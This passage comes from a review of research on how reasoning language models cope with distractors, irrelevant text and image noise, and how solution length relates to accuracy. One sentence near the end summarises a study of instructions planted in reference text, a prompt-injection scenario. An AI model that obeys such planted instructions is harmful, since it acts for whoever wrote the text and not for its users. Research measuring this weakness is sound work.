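| Qwen3 8B | 77.2% | 0.097 | 0.162 | 0.214 | 0.754 |

The two Llama 3.1 models make the best comparison because they have the same size and design. The distilled one was trained further on DeepSeek-R1's long written reasoning, and its answers on MATH fluctuated less than half as much. The choice of prompts doesn't explain the difference, which remained when both models received the prompts collected for Qwen3. The fluctuation scores were then 0.375 for the undistilled model and 0.147 for the distilled one.

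But the distilled model also solved many more problems, which by itself lowers fluctuation. A model that answers a question correctly under every prompt has a fluctuation score of 0 on that question. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 0, so fluctuation can fall without any gain in accuracy. The further training changed both accuracy and length, so comparing the two models can't show whether the gain in accuracy or the change in length made the answers more consistent.

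The measure may also count differences in format. Four answer options give a fluctuation of at most 0.463 over 20 prompts, when spread evenly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.467 on GPQA, a four-option test, with 20 prompts, so some of its outputs must have been something other than the four expected letters.

Wang and colleagues then compared fluctuation with the number of written steps, averaging over all models and datasets. Fluctuation generally fell as solutions got longer, except that it was also low for one-step solutions, which they attribute to the questions being trivially easy. In another experiment, they told the models to reason in exactly *K* steps, with *K* from 1 to 16. As *K* increased, fluctuation fell at first and then leveled off.

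Pooling the models could produce this trend by itself. Suppose Llama 3.1 usually writes about five steps and fluctuates at 0.37 whatever the length, while Qwen3 usually writes about fifteen and always fluctuates at 0.10. Most short solutions in the pool would then come from Llama and most long ones from Qwen3, so the average fluctuation would fall with length even though neither model becomes steadier by writing more. Wang and colleagues note that the reasoning-trained models write longer solutions, and those two models also fluctuate least. They plot curves for each model on MATH but don't report the values or use the curves to rule out this explanation.

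The instruction to use *K* steps should have helped isolate the effect of length, because it varies length within each model. But the models didn't follow it strictly, so the researchers grouped the solutions by the number of steps actually written. As a result, solutions of different lengths can also come from different models and questions.

The relationship between solution length and accuracy can also differ a good deal between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to MATH problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% in its best group to 44% in the group with the longest solutions. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84% of its longest solutions right, only a few points below its peak, so an average of the two models would not describe either one accurately.

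The fitted values of *γ* offer little support for the theory. All twelve are below 1, as Wang and colleagues assumed, but they fitted these values by treating the upper bound as the exact movement. The values also don't look like fixed properties of a model, since Qwen3's *γ* is 0.754 on MATH and 0.015 on GPQA. In the theory, a higher *γ* makes a model less robust, yet on all three datasets the distilled Llama has a higher *γ* than the ordinary one and fluctuates less. On MATH, the distilled model's *C* would have to be less than a quarter of the ordinary model's for its ceiling to be lower.

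Wang and colleagues also think larger models are steadier partly because they write more steps. Llama 3.1 70B's fluctuation on MATH was 0.284, against 0.366 for the 8B model, although its accuracy varied more from prompt to prompt. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that distractors generally hurt the larger ones less, with almost no difference between the 14 and 32 billion parameter models. Neither comparison held solution length fixed.

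### Longer answers that are less accurate

Unlike a change in wording, a distractor gives a model something new to calculate with. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model reasons for longer about a trivial question that contains distractors. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and inverse scaling means that accuracy falls as the model uses more of it.

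In their counting task, the researchers named two items, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2. Between the statement and the question, they inserted one to five distractors, either statements about probabilities and other numbers or pieces of Python code. They wrote 2,500 questions of each kind.

They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they specified how much the model should reason, using token budgets or settings such as "low" and "high". In the natural version, they left the length unspecified, collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

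With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, in both the natural and controlled versions. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural version. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable. With code as the distractor, Opus 4 fell to about 80% in the controlled version, R1 barely changed, and o3 improved with more reasoning.

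The written reasoning shows how some of these errors arise. A model often starts with the distractors, considers the simple answer, and then goes back to the distractors. It also tries to use all the information in the prompt, a tendency that may also lead models to use every number in a word problem.

More noise sometimes helped. One set of questions imitated famous puzzles. For example, one question gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. Models recognized the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation. In the controlled version, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because it made the puzzle harder to recognize.

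These effects didn't appear on ordinary math problems. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on GSM8K, and even on GSM-IC, which includes irrelevant sentences. Unlike word problems, the counting task needs almost no reasoning, so a model that reasons for longer can do little except try to use the distractors.

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues applied the natural version to harder tasks, ranking five answers to each question with and without the distractors that look relevant. Their eleven benchmarks contain 2,766 questions in total. For most of the benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these distractors, and a filter removed any that changed or revealed the answer.

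On clean questions, longer answers were less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of difficult logic problems, but more accurate on questions that require linking several facts and on retail customer-service tasks. With distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every test and for every model in the comparison. The distractors also made the answers longer overall. Lee and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

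They also measured Qwen3 4B's attention as it solved Gema and colleagues' counting questions. Its attention to the distractor's words was far higher on questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

Changing the prompt did little to help. A prompt meant to help models find the relevant passages raised Qwen3 4B's average score under these distractors from 24.6 to 25.0, and Qwen3 30B's from 41.6 to 42.2. The distilled Llama 8B's average rose from 6.3 to 14.4, but almost all of that gain comes from one customer-service test on which it went from 0.8% to 3.5%, because the averages are harmonic means, which weight low scores heavily. Three methods that automatically rewrite or reorganize the prompt didn't noticeably help either, and sometimes removed information that the model needed. Reinforcement learning with the extra reward for using the right source steadily reduced the share of reasoning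 that followed a distractor.

Gema and colleagues found a simpler remedy in a task where models predict students' grades from facts about their lives. When Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this, and most models' accuracy then stayed level as their reasoning got longer.

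### Is length a cause or a symptom?

Ranking several answers to the same question by length controls for the question's difficulty, which can cause both longer answers and more errors. But an attempt can also go wrong for other reasons and become longer as a result, and the ranking then makes length look far more harmful than it is.

Suppose a distractor confuses a model in 30% of its attempts, and the confusion always makes the solution both wrong and longer than the unconfused ones, which are all right. Among five independent attempts, the shortest is wrong only if the model was confused in all five, so it is right 99.8% of the time. The longest is right only if the model was never confused, which happens 17% of the time. Accuracy is 83 percentage points lower for the longest solutions than for the shortest, although length caused none of the errors.

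The controlled version is a better test because the researchers choose the length. DeepSeek-R1's 40-point drop disappeared there, which suggests that its long answers were mostly a result of confusion. Qwen3-32B also did worse on its longer answers in the natural version, but improved with a larger budget in the controlled one. Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both versions, so for that model longer reasoning probably causes errors on this task.

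Even in the controlled version, models followed the budgets only loosely, so a flat result could mean that the length hardly changed. Telling a model to think harder about a simple question involving two pieces of fruit may also suggest that the question contains a trick.

Experiments on problems without added noise also suggest that length itself matters little. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares solutions that follow the same plan in more or fewer words. For Qwen3 4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across ordinary samples and roughly zero among solutions that shared a plan. Some models did benefit from extra text that checked the answer, for example by substituting it back into the problem.

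However, failed attempts within a solution seem to make it less accurate. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that longer answers to the same question were less accurate, then tests a possible cause. When abandoned lines of reasoning were removed from the text, accuracy rose substantially. A wrong turn therefore lengthens a solution and also makes later steps more likely to go wrong. If a distractor causes the wrong turn, the extra length results from that first mistake, but the added text can still cause later ones.

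The effect of length also depends on how hard the question is for the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length makes little difference on questions a model almost always or almost never solves. On questions it sometimes solves, accuracy is highest when the solution is about as long as a correct answer usually is, or slightly shorter, and falls when it is much shorter or much longer. Distractors can move an easy question into this middle group. Some of the inverse scaling that Lee and colleagues saw may therefore occur because distractors made the questions harder, not because they changed the effect of length.

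### When noise shortens the reasoning

Noise can also shorten solutions. Rodionov and colleagues found that adding Shakespeare or an unrelated conversation to the prompt made reasoning models write up to 74% less. The table shows this reduction alongside the accuracy the models lost on the science questions.

| Model | Shortening, Shakespeare | Loss, Shakespeare | Shortening, conversation | Loss, conversation |
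|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 0.0 points | 74% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31% | 3.6 points | 58% | 8.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44% | 1.5 points | 63% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44% | 3.0 points | 62% | 1.3 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 20.7 points | 58% | 5.8 points |

How much a model shortens its reasoning is a poor predictor of how many points it loses. Gemini wrote a quarter of its usual reasoning after the conversation and lost less than a point, while GPT-OSS wrote a third of its usual amount after Shakespeare and lost 20.7 points. Much of the missing text may have been unnecessary. In a separate test on olympiad math problems, the losses were mainly on the medium and hard ones.

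The models mostly cut the checking at the end. With Shakespeare in the prompt, Qwen3-32B reached its first possible answer after 12% less text than usual, but wrote 36% less after that point. To test whether the noise itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished solutions and let the model continue the same solutions under different prompts, so only the prompt could explain a difference. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

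They then added "Wait, let's check everything again" to solutions that two models had written with Shakespeare text in the prompt. In one version the model continued with that text still in the prompt, and in the other they removed it first.

| Model | Clean accuracy | With Shakespeare | After checking, Shakespeare kept | After checking, Shakespeare removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
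| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

This is the most direct test of whether extra writing absorbs noise, because it lengthens existing solutions. Extra checking helped a little, and for Gemma it helped much more once the noise was removed. With only 400 test problems, the gains of about a point could be chance, but Gemma's gain of 4.8 points is less likely to be.

On the same problems, asking for maximum effort from the start reduced the loss from Shakespeare from 5.7 to 2.9 points for Gemma and from 6.7 to 3.9 for Qwen3.5, but increased it from 9.8 to 12.1 for GPT-OSS. Qwen3.5 wrote slightly less than before, while GPT-OSS wrote 14% more.

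These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues because the noise differed. Accuracy fell in both cases, but models wrote more when distractors resembled the question. They wrote less when the noise was Shakespeare, which they quickly dismissed as irrelevant before checking their work less.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests another kind of noise, instructions that appear inside reference text and that the model should ignore. Without written reasoning, larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones. Turning reasoning on didn't help every model, and seemed to help only those that were large enough or had a suitable architecture.

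### Distractors in images

When the noise is in the image, models that accept both images and text show a third pattern, in which accuracy falls but solution length barely changes. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, added one to four irrelevant objects to pictures and geometry diagrams. Four reasoning models became less accurate at every solution length without writing much more. When the researchers put irrelevant sentences in the question instead, the models wrote longer answers and accuracy fell as length grew, as in Gema and colleagues' experiments. Irrelevant text drawn inside the image had the same effect as an added object, so the pattern depended on whether the noise was in the image or the prompt.

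In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, using 506 images with a misleading but irrelevant detail added. Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost 6.3 points, and five reasoning models built on it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL 8B lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. With about 500 images, several of these gaps could individually be due to chance, but the reasoning model lost more in all six comparisons. When the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded the images instead, the reasoning models held up about as well as the ordinary ones.
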